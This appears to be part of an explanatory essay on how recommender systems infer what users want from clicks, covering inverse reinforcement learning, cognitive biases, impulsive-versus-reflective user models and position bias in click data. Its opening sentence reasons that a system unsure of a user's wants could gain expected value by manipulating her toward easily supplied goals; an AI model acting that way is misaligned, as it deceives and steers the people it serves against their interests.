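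When a system is unsure what a user truly wants, manipulating the user may have a higher expected value than satisfying their present wants. Suppose satisfying Mina's present wants is worth 5, but the system could instead make her pursue something that is easy to supply in large amounts. If there is a 1% chance that she truly wants this, and supplying it would then be worth 1,000, manipulation has an expected value of at least 10.

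### Harmless and harmful errors in the model

A model of how Mina's preferences lead to her clicks may be roughly right but wrong in some details. Skalse and Abate studied how much such errors matter. In their framework, one rule turns the person's true reward function into behaviour, but the analyst assumes a different rule and finds a reward function that would produce the same behaviour under it. They then measure the distance between the true and inferred reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the two rank all possible policies identically, at 1 they rank them in opposite orders, and around 0.5 they are roughly unrelated.

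A wrong value of β does no harm on this measure. Skalse and Abate showed in an earlier 2023 paper that an analyst who assumes the wrong β still recovers the right ranking of policies. Replacing β = 1 with β = 2, for example, halves every value, so the ranking stays the same. Skalse and Abate also showed that the Boltzmann model identifies the best policies as long as the person takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes.

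The result about β holds only if the sign is right, as the third account of Mina shows, and only if a single β applies to all of a person's choices. If Mina chose twice as carefully when shopping as when reading her feed, an analyst who assumed one β for both would overestimate the strength of her shopping preferences, relative to the rest, by a factor of two. Real logs probably often mix careful and careless choices.

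A wrong discount rate is much worse. Suppose Mina weights the next step at 0.90 and the analyst assumes 0.91. Opening a certain page and leaving it is worth nothing to her. The analyst's model also allows a reward function that gives 91 for opening the page and −100 for leaving it, because 91 − 0.91 × 100 = 0. But at Mina's true rate, that visit would be worth 91 − 0.90 × 100 = 1, as much as the difference between posts A and B. With amounts of 9,100 and −10,000, the error would be 100. The error can stay hidden while a system uses the same wrong rate, then appear when someone corrects the rate but keeps the reward function.

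Errors about the transition function cause similar problems. Suppose the analyst believes that opening a recipe leads to more recipes 50% of the time. A reward function that gives 10 if more recipes follow and −10 if they don't would then average zero, as would one that always gives zero. If more recipes actually follow 80% of the time, the first averages 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, while the second still averages zero. This is a practical problem for platforms because engineers keep changing the ranking system.

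Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the assumed discount rate or transition function, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions. For the discount rate, this holds wherever people's actions affect what happens next. The theorems apply to the standard models in inverse reinforcement learning, including the Boltzmann model, which is still the default.

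Small errors about how a person behaves can also reverse the inferred preference. The Boltzmann model predicts that Mina would click A 50.25% of the time if she preferred it by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if she preferred B by 0.01. An analyst would need roughly 150,000 clicks to tell either figure reliably from 50%, and a slight tendency to click the top post could reverse the answer. Mina would lose little from this mistake, since she is nearly indifferent, but the distance measure counts it as a complete reversal because it ignores the strength of preferences.

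These worst-case results show that a badly wrong reward function can fit the data, not that an algorithm will usually choose it. The examples above need large gains and losses that almost exactly cancel, which an analyst could reasonably consider unlikely. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the set of allowed reward functions might avoid some of the problems. But it is difficult to make sure that the limited set still includes the true reward function.

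### A procrastinator, a long plan and a closed café

More ordinary errors can also lead to confident mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1 and later brings a reward of R, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. She waits until the ninth day to do it. An analyst who can see only whether she works or waits tries to infer R.

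A fully rational Alice would do the task on the first day or never, since waiting gains her nothing. The Boltzmann model allows for some randomness, but under it each day of waiting is still evidence that she does not care. With β = 3 and the tiny penalty ignored, if R is 3, working today and working tomorrow are about equally good, so she has a 50% chance of waiting on any day before the last. The chance of six waits in a row is about 1.6%. If R is 0, waiting is better than working by 1, so she has a 95% chance of waiting each day and about a 75% chance of waiting all six days. After six days of waiting, the evidence favours R = 0 by about 48 to 1.

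Steinhardt and Evans ran a fuller version in which the analyst also had to estimate the amount of noise. After six days, the Boltzmann model gave a very high probability that Alice valued the task less than the effort it would take. When she finished it on the last day, the model could explain the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour, so the estimate of R went back to roughly where it had started.

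They compared this with a model that allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people give much more weight to the present. A common version divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + t. Suppose R is 2.5 and arrives the day after Alice works. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25, while working tomorrow seems to be worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she puts it off. The next day she faces the same comparison. On the ninth day she can no longer wait, and 0.25 is better than nothing, so she works. Someone who values the task at two and a half times the effort can therefore behave exactly as Alice did. In the simulation, the model that allowed for discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

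This works because Steinhardt and Evans had thought of the right bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, a common error called the planning fallacy. An analyst who attributed the delay to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

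Testing predictions may not expose a mistake of this kind. In the example of the 99 days of boring work, a theory could identify the goal correctly but wrongly predict two days off along the way. It would get 98 days right, one fewer than the theory that the person enjoys the work, so an analyst who judged the theories by accuracy would choose the wrong motive.

The details of a person's behaviour might reveal the motive, since people working towards a goal do boring tasks differently from people who enjoy them. Steinhardt and Evans take this possibility seriously but warn that a more realistic model does not always predict better. In language modelling, programs that treated text as a simple chain of words predicted the next word better than programs built on the trees of nested phrases that linguists use to describe sentences. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions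 that depend most on motives, which here would mean testing what the person does when offered a shortcut to the goal.

The walk to the closed café is also hard to interpret because the log does not record beliefs. Similarly, someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill or may want its side effects. Steinhardt and Evans also imagine an algorithm that watches someone forget passwords and concludes that the person likes resetting them.

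### Why unlimited data may not be enough

In a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. He considered it a wide open problem to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants, even if the person were making simple decisions in a toy world.

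A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces everything the person does, including the mistakes. To help someone do better than they would alone, a system needs a model of human error to identify which parts of their behaviour to leave out. Christiano therefore calls this error model "the main affair" and expects it to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. The usual machine learning approach of training a model to predict actions more accurately cannot supply it, because greater accuracy does not necessarily make a model better at separating good decisions from bad ones.

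Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, in which people behave nearly rationally and a simple model of their errors is good enough. The Google Maps study fits this description. His examples of harder tasks are designing a city, running a company and setting good policies. Decisions about what to read on a feed are much smaller, but people often make them carelessly and their effects can add up over years, so a simple error model may not work there either.

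### Learning biases from data

Biases can make it easier to infer what people want. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which someone can reach one of two prizes only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whatever the prizes are worth, so their behaviour reveals nothing about the prizes' value to them. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the prize they value more, which reveals their preference. An analyst who knew about the optimism would therefore learn more from the over-optimistic person, but it is difficult to find out which biases a person has.

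Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from behaviour. They simulated people moving around small grids, where some squares gave rewards and others penalties. Some of the people acted optimally, while others were short-sighted, discounted hyperbolically or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version. A neural network learned how a person turned rewards into actions, and the researchers then used it to infer rewards on other grids. They scored the inferred rewards by how much of the best possible reward a system could earn by pursuing them.

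To get round Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the researchers had to add information. In one version, they gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 examples, and it obtained 89.5% of the possible reward on average. In the other, they gave it no rewards but first trained it to imitate an optimal person, and it averaged about 85%. Learning the biases helped, since the same network averaged 79.7% when it assumed Boltzmann-rational choice and 67.0% when it assumed optimal choice.

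The researchers still concluded that the gain from learning people's biases was small compared with the loss from using a neural network, which plans only approximately. For a person who acted optimally, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the possible reward, while the networks that learned the biases earned about 87%. The exact planner also did well for people who were biased but never acted at random. However, it earned only 8.7% for people with ordinary Boltzmann noise, and its average of 71.9% was well below that of the learned models. Since real people are noisy, learning the biases may deserve more credit than the researchers gave it.

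A result from Shah and colleagues supports Christiano's point about prediction. Without initial training on optimal behaviour, one version of their network predicted an optimal person's actions on new grids with 72.4% accuracy, compared with about 63% with that training. But a system that pursued the rewards this version had inferred earned only 2.6% of the possible reward. The network had learned a combination of wants and planning that predicted behaviour well but was almost useless for working out what the person wanted.

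These people were all simulated, and each had the same bias on every grid. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks. A platform would also struggle to find thousands of situations in which it already knew what someone wanted.

### Inferring false beliefs from known goals

Beliefs may be easier to recover, at least when the analyst can give people a goal. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that people act sensibly given what they believe about the effects of their actions. They observe people doing tasks with known goals and infer the beliefs that would make the actions reasonable. They then keep those beliefs fixed and infer what the same people want in new tasks.

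In one simulation, researchers scrambled the controls of a user moving around a grid, so that the "left" button might move the user down. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the user's rewards because it treated each wrong turn as evidence about where the user wanted to go. It succeeded after the researchers first inferred which way the user thought each button led. Another method, which estimated rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than inferring the beliefs first.

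They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. Their actions made more sense if they believed the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers then built an assistant that worked out where each player was trying to go and adjusted the controls to get there. Players made significantly more successful landings with its help. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

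The study used nine landing sites because the method can infer the wrong beliefs from a single task. If everyone has the same target, an algorithm can explain any action by inferring that the player believes every button leads there. That belief can't explain everyone's actions when people have different targets. The method also needs a fairly simple model of what people might believe, and for games like this one the model had no more than seven parameters.

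A platform could use a similar method to measure people's beliefs about its ranking system. Mina, for example, might avoid celebrity gossip because she thinks one click will fill her feed with it. Researchers could ask volunteers to make their feeds show more gardening and observe how many posts they click before they expect a change. This would not work if volunteers had little interest in the goal, and people's beliefs about a feed are probably more complicated than their beliefs about gravity in a game.

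### Assumptions and other evidence

Both methods depend on assumptions that logs cannot provide. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a reasonable want or a mistake. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts never imply what ought to be without a further premise.

Some normative assumptions are easy to accept, such as that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want. This assumption rules out the explanation that Mina clicks on posts she dislikes. It helps much less with Steinhardt and Evans's smoker, who would keep smoking in almost any circumstances. Calling his behaviour an addiction or a preference requires a judgement about smoking and about him.

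People constantly make such judgements about one another and often agree, so they must share some assumptions. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. A company that chose the assumptions for its users would be partly deciding which preferences are inferred from the log.

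Another option, which Skalse and Abate recommend exploring, is to combine behaviour with other kinds of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and think her cards are strong, or she may want to please him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. She makes the same call either way, but she is thinking about her cards in the first case and his manner in the second. Researchers could use that difference only if they could tell what her thoughts referred to, which is much harder with a brain than with a computer program.

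In principle, the theorem also applies to the simpler method of asking Alice what she wants, because her answers are behaviour too. A complete policy already includes her answer to every possible question, and an analyst still has to assume something about how those answers relate to what she wants. People may lie or misunderstand themselves, and the order of the questions can change their answers.

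Assuming that people usually answer simple questions honestly is still easier to defend than most assumptions about what a click means. Answers and clicks also tend to mislead for different reasons. Someone who walked to a closed café can explain that they wanted a coffee, and a procrastinator can say on day six that the paper she has been putting off matters to her. Either answer would correct a mistaken inference that more observations of the same behaviour might only reinforce.

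## Models of users whose behaviour departs from what they value

An analyst cannot separate what people want from how they choose using a log alone, and so has to assume something about their mistakes. On a feed, one common mistake is to keep scrolling after it stops being worthwhile. The Boltzmann model treats this as random noise or as a sign that the person likes scrolling. Several researchers have instead built models in which people predictably act against their own wishes, and worked out what a platform could still learn about them.

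### An impulsive system and a reflective one

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. Like the host, the platform in their model aims to make its users happy, but it sees only how long they stay. The researchers left profit out of the model to show that a platform with good intentions could still do harm.

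Each user has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item it has just seen. System 2 is reflective and thinks ahead. Four numbers describe a session on Mina's feed:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what Mina would otherwise do in the time an item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2's interest continues.
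- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, which then moves on to the next item before system 2 can stop.

The researchers call p the content's *moreishness*. A session has two phases. While system 2 is interested, Mina gains v − W per item on average, and this phase lasts an average of 1/(1 − q) items. After that she would like to leave, but she can do so only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average. She gets nothing from these items and loses W on each one. If she visits at all, then

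expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether Mina opens the app, based on what usually happens once she does. If the first formula gives a negative number, she doesn't open it, so her utility and session length are both zero.

Here are three feeds with W = 1 and v = 1.5:

| q | p | Items she wants | Items seen on impulse | Session length | Utility |
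|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.84 | 0.2 | 6.25 | 0.25 | 6.5 | 2.875 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 0, because she quits | 0 (a visit would give −0.5) |

Mina's average session is equally long on the first two feeds, but she gets almost three times as much utility from the second. The third feed is the same as the first but with more moreish content. If engineers gradually raised p from 0.6, her session length, the company's main measure of success, would rise steadily to about 7.5 items while her utility fell towards zero. Once p passed about 0.71, she would delete the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

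More detailed records of session length would distinguish the first two feeds, because session lengths vary more on the second. They would not solve the problem, though, because swapping the values of p and q changes Mina's utility but leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. If v is 3, for example, her utility is 8.5 with q = 0.8 and p = 0.6, but 1.0 with q = 0.6 and p = 0.8.

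### Telling junk food from salad

A platform should not always make its content less moreish, since content that appeals to impulse may also be better. Suppose v = 1.5 + p, while q stays at 0.8. Mina's utility rises from 2.5 when p is zero to about 4.0 when p is 0.55, so longer sessions are good for her up to that point. As p rises further, her sessions keep getting longer, to almost 12 items, but her utility falls to zero.

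Session length can also mislead when impulse plays no part. A short repair video might have v = 3 and q = 0.5, which gives a session of 2 items and a utility of 4. A drawn-out series on the same repair might have v = 1.5 and q = 0.8, which gives a session of 5 items and a utility of 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising session length can go wrong in their model in only two ways. Either the content that keeps people longest is more moreish than the content that serves them best, or it holds their interest for longer but is worth less per item. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything is worth about the same, maximising session length is nearly ideal.

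A platform needs other evidence to find out which kind of content it has, such as a short survey after some sessions. When q is larger than p, satisfaction eventually rises with session length, because a very long session probably means the person stayed interested. When p is larger, satisfaction eventually falls. A survey could therefore separate the two feeds with swapped values. The number of active users also helps, since longer sessions combined with fewer active users suggest junk food.

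Design changes can also serve as tests. Suppose v = 2, q = 0.8 and p = 0.8, and the platform replaces every tenth post with a suggestion to take a break. The break takes as long as a post, has no value, doesn't appeal to impulse and leaves system 2's interest unchanged. Mina's average session shortens from 9 items to about 8.1, and her utility rises from 1.0 to about 1.9. If p were 0.1, the breaks would lower her utility from 4.9 to 4.3. If many people leave at the breaks, the platform can infer that its content is moreish.

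Similarly, if autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that such inferences depend on the designer's beliefs about how autoplay affects people, which the designer cannot get from the data.

### Why system 2 gets the final say

All these utilities belong to system 2. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe a person as having two conflicting sets of preferences, but they choose to treat system 2's as the real ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and the results depend on it. On the first feed, Mina loses 1.5 by scrolling on impulse. If the fun of each impulsive item were worth 1 and counted towards her welfare, she would lose nothing, and making the feed more moreish would do her no harm.

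Taking system 2's side is reasonable when someone regrets an evening of scrolling. But reflective choices can also be poor guides to what a person will enjoy. In *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck recall that one of them joined Netflix when it still posted DVDs and ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours. The disc went back four months later, unwatched. (The subscriber did finally see the film, on a 15-hour flight.)

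The model also gives system 2 the power to predict how a visit will go and to stay away if the visit would make Mina worse off on average. Therefore, nobody in the model regularly uses a platform that harms them. Habits could lead real users to do so, but the researchers leave out habits and any other change in users over time. They also assume that items later in a session are much like the earlier ones.

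### Predicting behaviour or inferring mental states

In *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023), the same three researchers and the economist Jens Ludwig argue more broadly that many machine learning algorithms predict behaviour when their designers want to know about a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgement. They call working back from the behaviour to the mental state an *inversion problem*.

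The researchers compare interpreting clicks to interpreting sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long sound takes to return, but these times are useless without the physics of sound in water. The researchers argue that interpreting clicks also requires a theory, in this case a psychological one, even though clicks seem easier to interpret. Like Christiano, they argue that more data cannot supply this theory.

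Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and reorders it. The owner cannot resist Doritos and copes by buying only a few small bags. The pantry detects that these run out quickly and orders large ones. It predicts the owner's behaviour correctly, but the large bags undo the owner's method of self-control.

The argument also applies to experts. Developers usually use radiologists' diagnoses to train software that reads X-rays, and some studies suggest that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Software that copies the diagnoses will copy those errors. Correcting for tiredness would require a record of how long each radiologist had been working, which the researchers say developers typically don't collect.

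For platforms, they suggest comparing behaviours that involve different amounts of thought. Clicking is fairly automatic, while reading an article to the end or writing a comment is usually more deliberate. If a type of post gets many clicks but few readers finish it, the clicks probably overstate its value. Giving more weight to deliberate behaviour would reduce the bias but not remove it, because even a comment can be impulsive. To estimate what people would do if they deliberated fully, an analyst needs a mathematical model of how impulsiveness affects choices. Psychologists have mostly established the direction of such effects, but not their size.

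Imperfect corrections can still help. Search engines improved when engineers corrected for people's tendency to click whatever is near the top, even without a full theory of what searchers want. Small surveys can also help a lot if the people and posts in them resemble those elsewhere on the platform. *The Inversion Problem* defines preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and acknowledges in a footnote that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. There is therefore no direct way to check whether an inversion has succeeded.

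### Return visits as evidence of value

One proposed solution is to look at when people come back instead of what they do during a visit. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Meta, assumes that a tempting session makes a return visit more likely for a short time, while a useful one does so for longer.

They use a *Hawkes process*, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. (Seismologists use such models for aftershocks.) A user's rate of visits is a constant plus a contribution from every past session:

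extra visits per unit of time = α₁β₁ exp(−β₁t) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂t)

Here t is the time since that session. The first term is system 1's and the second is system 2's. α₁ and α₂ are the average numbers of return visits that each system prompts, and they depend on what the user saw. β₁ and β₂ determine how quickly the effects fade, and β₁ is larger.

In their simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. Suppose time is in days and Mina has a tempting session with α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1. Her rate of visits immediately rises by 1.7 a day, but a day later the increase is only 0.07. A useful session with the two α values swapped raises the rate by 0.8 at first and by 0.15 a day later. Each session prompts half a return visit on average, so the timing of returns would distinguish the sessions but the number of returns would not.

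Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the timing of visits identifies both parts of the model. The proof assumes that the two effects fade at different speeds. When the researchers made the speeds equal in a simulation, their estimates of what the user found useful and what the user found tempting became very poor. The proof also assumes that what the user sees doesn't depend on when they visited before, but a real feed usually adapts to each visit.

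The method also needs a lot of data. In the simulation that varied the speeds, the researchers used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. The researchers suggest pooling users who behave alike, but this works only if those users also value the same things.

They tested the method only on data generated by their own model, so they have not shown that real people return for the reasons the model assumes. They cite evidence that usefulness and long-term use go together, but they explicitly leave out long-term addiction. If Mina had opened the app every morning for years out of habit, the method could count that habit as lasting value. It could also undervalue a guide that helped her fix her boiler so well that she never needed to come back.

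### One button as an anchor

Another approach starts from a signal people give deliberately. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, studied Twitter's automated notifications, such as a message that several people had liked a post. Users could press a button labelled "See less often" on these notifications. The researchers assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value, and used it as an *anchor* for interpreting users' other actions. They treated whether a user valued a notification as a hidden yes-or-no variable, and fitted their model to three days of data from millions of users.

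Twitter had sent some notifications at random and let an algorithm choose others. The researchers assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. To illustrate the method with made-up numbers, suppose users click on 10% of the random notifications and 20% of the chosen ones. If they also click on 10% of the chosen notifications they don't value, they must click on 30% of those they do, since the average of 10% and 30% is 20%. Three quarters of the clicks on chosen notifications are therefore on valued ones.

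Now suppose that people press the button on 1% of the chosen notifications they click. These presses must all be on the quarter that they don't value, so they press it on 4% of that quarter. If they press it on 0.2% of the clicked notifications whose posts they also retweet, then one twentieth of those notifications are ones they don't value, and the estimated probability that they value a clicked notification whose post they retweet is 95%.

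The estimates from the real data were:

| Behaviour | Estimated probability that the user valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicking on it | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | 0.77 |
| Replying | 0.93 |
| Retweeting | 0.96 |
| Staying on the post for more than 20 seconds | 0.99 |
| Quoting the post | 1.00 |

The order of the estimates is more meaningful than the numbers, which depend on the assumption that users value half of the chosen notifications. The estimates can also capture combinations of behaviour. Spending a long time in the app was strong evidence of value (0.91) if the user had entered it by opening the notification from the phone's home screen. It was weak evidence (0.64) if they had clicked on the notification when already in the app.

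In another version of the model, clicking on a notification counted as evidence against valuing it, with a probability of 0.32. The researchers found that people often clicked to see what a notification was about before pressing "See less often". Once they added this link to the model, the estimates looked sensible. They therefore judged the model partly by whether it agreed with their expectations. They list comparing its estimates with users' survey answers among the checks still to do.

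The method also assumes that people who dislike a notification are equally likely to press the button whatever else they do with the post. Someone who replies in anger may never think to press it, and the model would then count the angry reply as a sign of value. Milli and colleagues give angry replies as an example of engagement without value, yet replies score 0.93. The same problem could affect moreish posts, because people absorbed in them have little reason to stop and ask for fewer.

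### Comparing choices with ratings, or across menus

Anwar and colleagues use ratings as their second source of evidence. In their model, each film or video has some *enrichment*, which is what the user really wants from it, and some *temptation*. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it afterwards, but the researchers assume that enrichment counts for more in ratings, because people think more carefully when rating. A film that people seldom choose but rate highly is therefore probably enriching and not very tempting.

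Their model describes which item people choose, whereas the two-system model describes how long they stay. It also shows why a platform shouldn't simply recommend the most enriching item. Suppose Mina's choices give enrichment a weight of 30% and temptation a weight of 70%. A documentary with enrichment 10 and temptation 2 scores 4.4. If her alternative is another app with enrichment 1 and temptation 8, which scores 5.9, she will choose the app. A comedy with 6 for both would score 6.0 and win, so recommending it would do her more good than recommending the documentary. If she were avoiding revision for an exam, it might be best to recommend nothing.

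The researchers tested their method in simulations and on film ratings from MovieLens, where it did better than methods that ignored temptation. They say it suits film and video services better than social feeds, where people see each post almost as soon as the platform recommends it. It would fail if people rated films to look cultured, or gave high ratings to whatever had held their attention.

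Researchers can even separate two systems using choices alone, provided the log shows what else was on offer. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, assume that a person reflects and picks the best option with probability α, and otherwise chooses on impulse, with probabilities proportional to each option's attractiveness. They prove that choices from menus of two and three options are enough to recover α, the reflective ranking and the attractiveness of every option.

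For example, suppose Mina picks a recipe over a gossip story 55% of the time. When the platform adds a quiz, her choices become 52% recipe, 36% gossip and 12% quiz. In the Boltzmann model, the quiz would reduce the other two shares by the same proportion. Instead, gossip loses a fifth of its share and the recipe only about a twentieth, which suggests that the quiz could not have displaced some of her recipe choices. In Masatlioglu and Vu's model, these figures imply that she reflects 40% of the time and then chooses the recipe. The other 60% of the time she chooses on impulse, and gossip is three times as attractive to her as either the recipe or the quiz.

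This result depends on the assumed form of the model, so it doesn't contradict the theorem that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences. The data show only that one part of her behaviour is steady and another varies, and the steady part could equally be a compulsion. Masatlioglu and Vu point out that the same formula could also describe someone who follows a recommended ranking with probability α.

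### Users who train the algorithm

Users can try to teach a platform what they want instead of waiting for it to infer this. Shirali (2025) asks when this is worth the effort in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*. In one example, someone wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. The music service earns more when people listen longer, and the singer keeps them listening longer. The listener's system 2 decides whether to play what the service suggests, and system 1 decides how long to listen.

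The listener can refuse the singer's songs so that the service learns to suggest calm music. Let r(a) be the reward from a tempting suggestion, r(b) the larger reward from a calm one, and γ the weight that the listener gives to the next suggestion relative to the current one. In the hardest case, so many other users prefer the singer that the service recommends those songs by default, and refusing them only some of the time won't change its mind. Refusing outright gives the listener nothing now and r(b) from then on, while giving in yields r(a) every time. Refusing is better if γ is greater than r(a)/r(b), which Shirali writes as a condition on how far ahead the listener looks:

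1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

If calm music is worth 1 to the listener and the singer is worth 0.8, the listener has to look more than 5 suggestions ahead. If the singer is worth 0.95, the listener has to look more than 20 ahead. Less patient listeners accept the suggestions the service favours.

A button that lets users show disinterest with little effort, such as one extra click, makes this easier. Suppose the singer is worth 0.8 and keeps people listening twice as long as calm music, and the effort of a click counts as a loss of 0.05. The required horizon then falls from 5 suggestions to about 3.3. The button helps less as temptation grows, and if the singer keeps people listening ten times as long, the horizon falls only to about 4.9.

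Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has learned how different kinds of users behave. The model also assumes that system 2 alone decides whether to engage, although some people open a tempting video before they have thought about it.

Strategic refusals also make logs harder to interpret. The listener skips songs that they love, and an analyst who assumes each skip reflects the listener's taste will conclude that they dislike the singer. The mistake would do little harm during working hours, but it would matter in the evening, when the listener might want to hear those songs.

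## Experiments and surveys that compare clicks with what users want

Models of impulsive users predict that clicks overstate the value of some posts, but the models cannot show how large the error is for real people. To measure it, researchers need a second record of what the same people want, usually their answers to questions. They also need to know which posts those people looked at.

### Search results in a different order

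In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eye movements of Cornell students as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. Separate judges ranked the results by how promising they looked.

The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first far more. This could have been because Google had put the better result on top, so in a second round the researchers changed the order for some students, without any student suspecting it. One group saw Google's own ranking, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page of results in reverse order.

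In some cases, a student clicked only one of the top two results and the judges thought one of the two was better. In the first two groups combined, these students chose the better result 34 times out of 36 when it was on top, but only 9 times out of 24 when it was second. They apparently trusted Google's order more than their own reading of the results. This *trust bias* is one form of *position bias*, in which an item gets more clicks because of where it appears. Position bias also arises because people don't look at everything. Only five or six results fitted on the screen, and students paid much less attention to the rest.

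The quality of the results still affected clicks. On reversed pages, the average click moved from position 2.7 down to 4.0, and students clicked less often. But judges rated the results they clicked near the top of those pages as worse than the ones other students clicked. Students may therefore click a result on a poor page that they would skip on a good one. The researchers had usable eye-movement data for only five or six students per group, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

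Joachims and colleagues concluded that clicks work better as comparisons between results. If someone clicks the third result and skips the first two, the third probably looked better to them. In the first round, such comparisons agreed with the judges 81% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 90% of the time. This is strong evidence that clicks carry information about what people want, but looking up a fact is an easy case because the student has a clear goal and a stranger can judge which result serves it.

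The order of the clicks was less informative. In the first round of the search study, the later of two clicks was on the more promising result 67% of the time, contrary to the assumption in Wei and Liu's method that people click the most appealing item first. On reversed pages, this happened 29% of the time, though there were very few cases.

### Counting a click for more when few people looked

Comparing clicked results with skipped ones always favours the lower-ranked result, as Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) explain in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*. A click on the third result counts as evidence that it is better than the first two, but a click on the first result produces no comparison. A system trained on these comparisons therefore tends to reverse the ranking.

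One way to correct for an item's position is to divide each click by the probability that the person examined the item. Suppose a feed shows post A in the top slot and post B in the second on 1,000 visits. People examine the top slot 90% of the time and the second 40%.

| | Clicks | Chance of being examined | Corrected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, top slot | 270 | 0.9 | 270 / 0.9 = 300 |
| Post B, second slot | 200 | 0.4 | 200 / 0.4 = 500 |

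A gets more clicks, but B would get more if everyone looked at both. Each click on B represents 2.5 people who would have clicked it if they had seen it, 1.5 of whom never did.

Correcting clicks for position requires a log that records where each post appeared. It also requires the probability that people examine each of the two slots, which ordinary logs don't contain. If post A is always on top and post B always second, B's lower click count could mean that fewer people looked at it or that fewer people liked it. The platform can find out by swapping the posts on a small random share of visits. If A's click rate falls from 27% to 12% in the second slot, people examine that slot about 0.44 times (12/27) as often as the top one. This ratio is enough to rank the posts without the exact probabilities.

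Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke prove a similar result in *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) for a model that many companies use. The model adds a position effect and a relevance effect to get the log-odds of a click. If A only ever appears on top, adding 1 to the effect of the top slot and subtracting 1 from A's relevance leaves every prediction unchanged, so more data of the same kind cannot show which pair of numbers is right. The log has to contain posts that link the positions. It is enough if some posts appear in slots one and two, and others in slots two and three. Similar posts in different slots can link the positions approximately if the model treats similar posts alike.

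Better ranking systems can make this harder, because a system that reliably puts the best post on top produces few swaps. Earlier researchers had found that models learned less from the clicks such systems collected. Hager and colleagues found that missing swaps were only part of the problem, because the way a system places items can also amplify the errors of a model that describes users' behaviour imperfectly.

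In simulations by Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, a system trained on uncorrected clicks barely improved with more data. With enough data, the corrected version performed almost as well as one trained on human relevance judgements, even though about a third of the simulated clicks were on irrelevant results. But with little data, the uncorrected version did better. If people examine a slot only 2% of the time, the correction counts one accidental tap there as 50 clicks. Limiting the largest weights reduces this problem but restores some of the bias.

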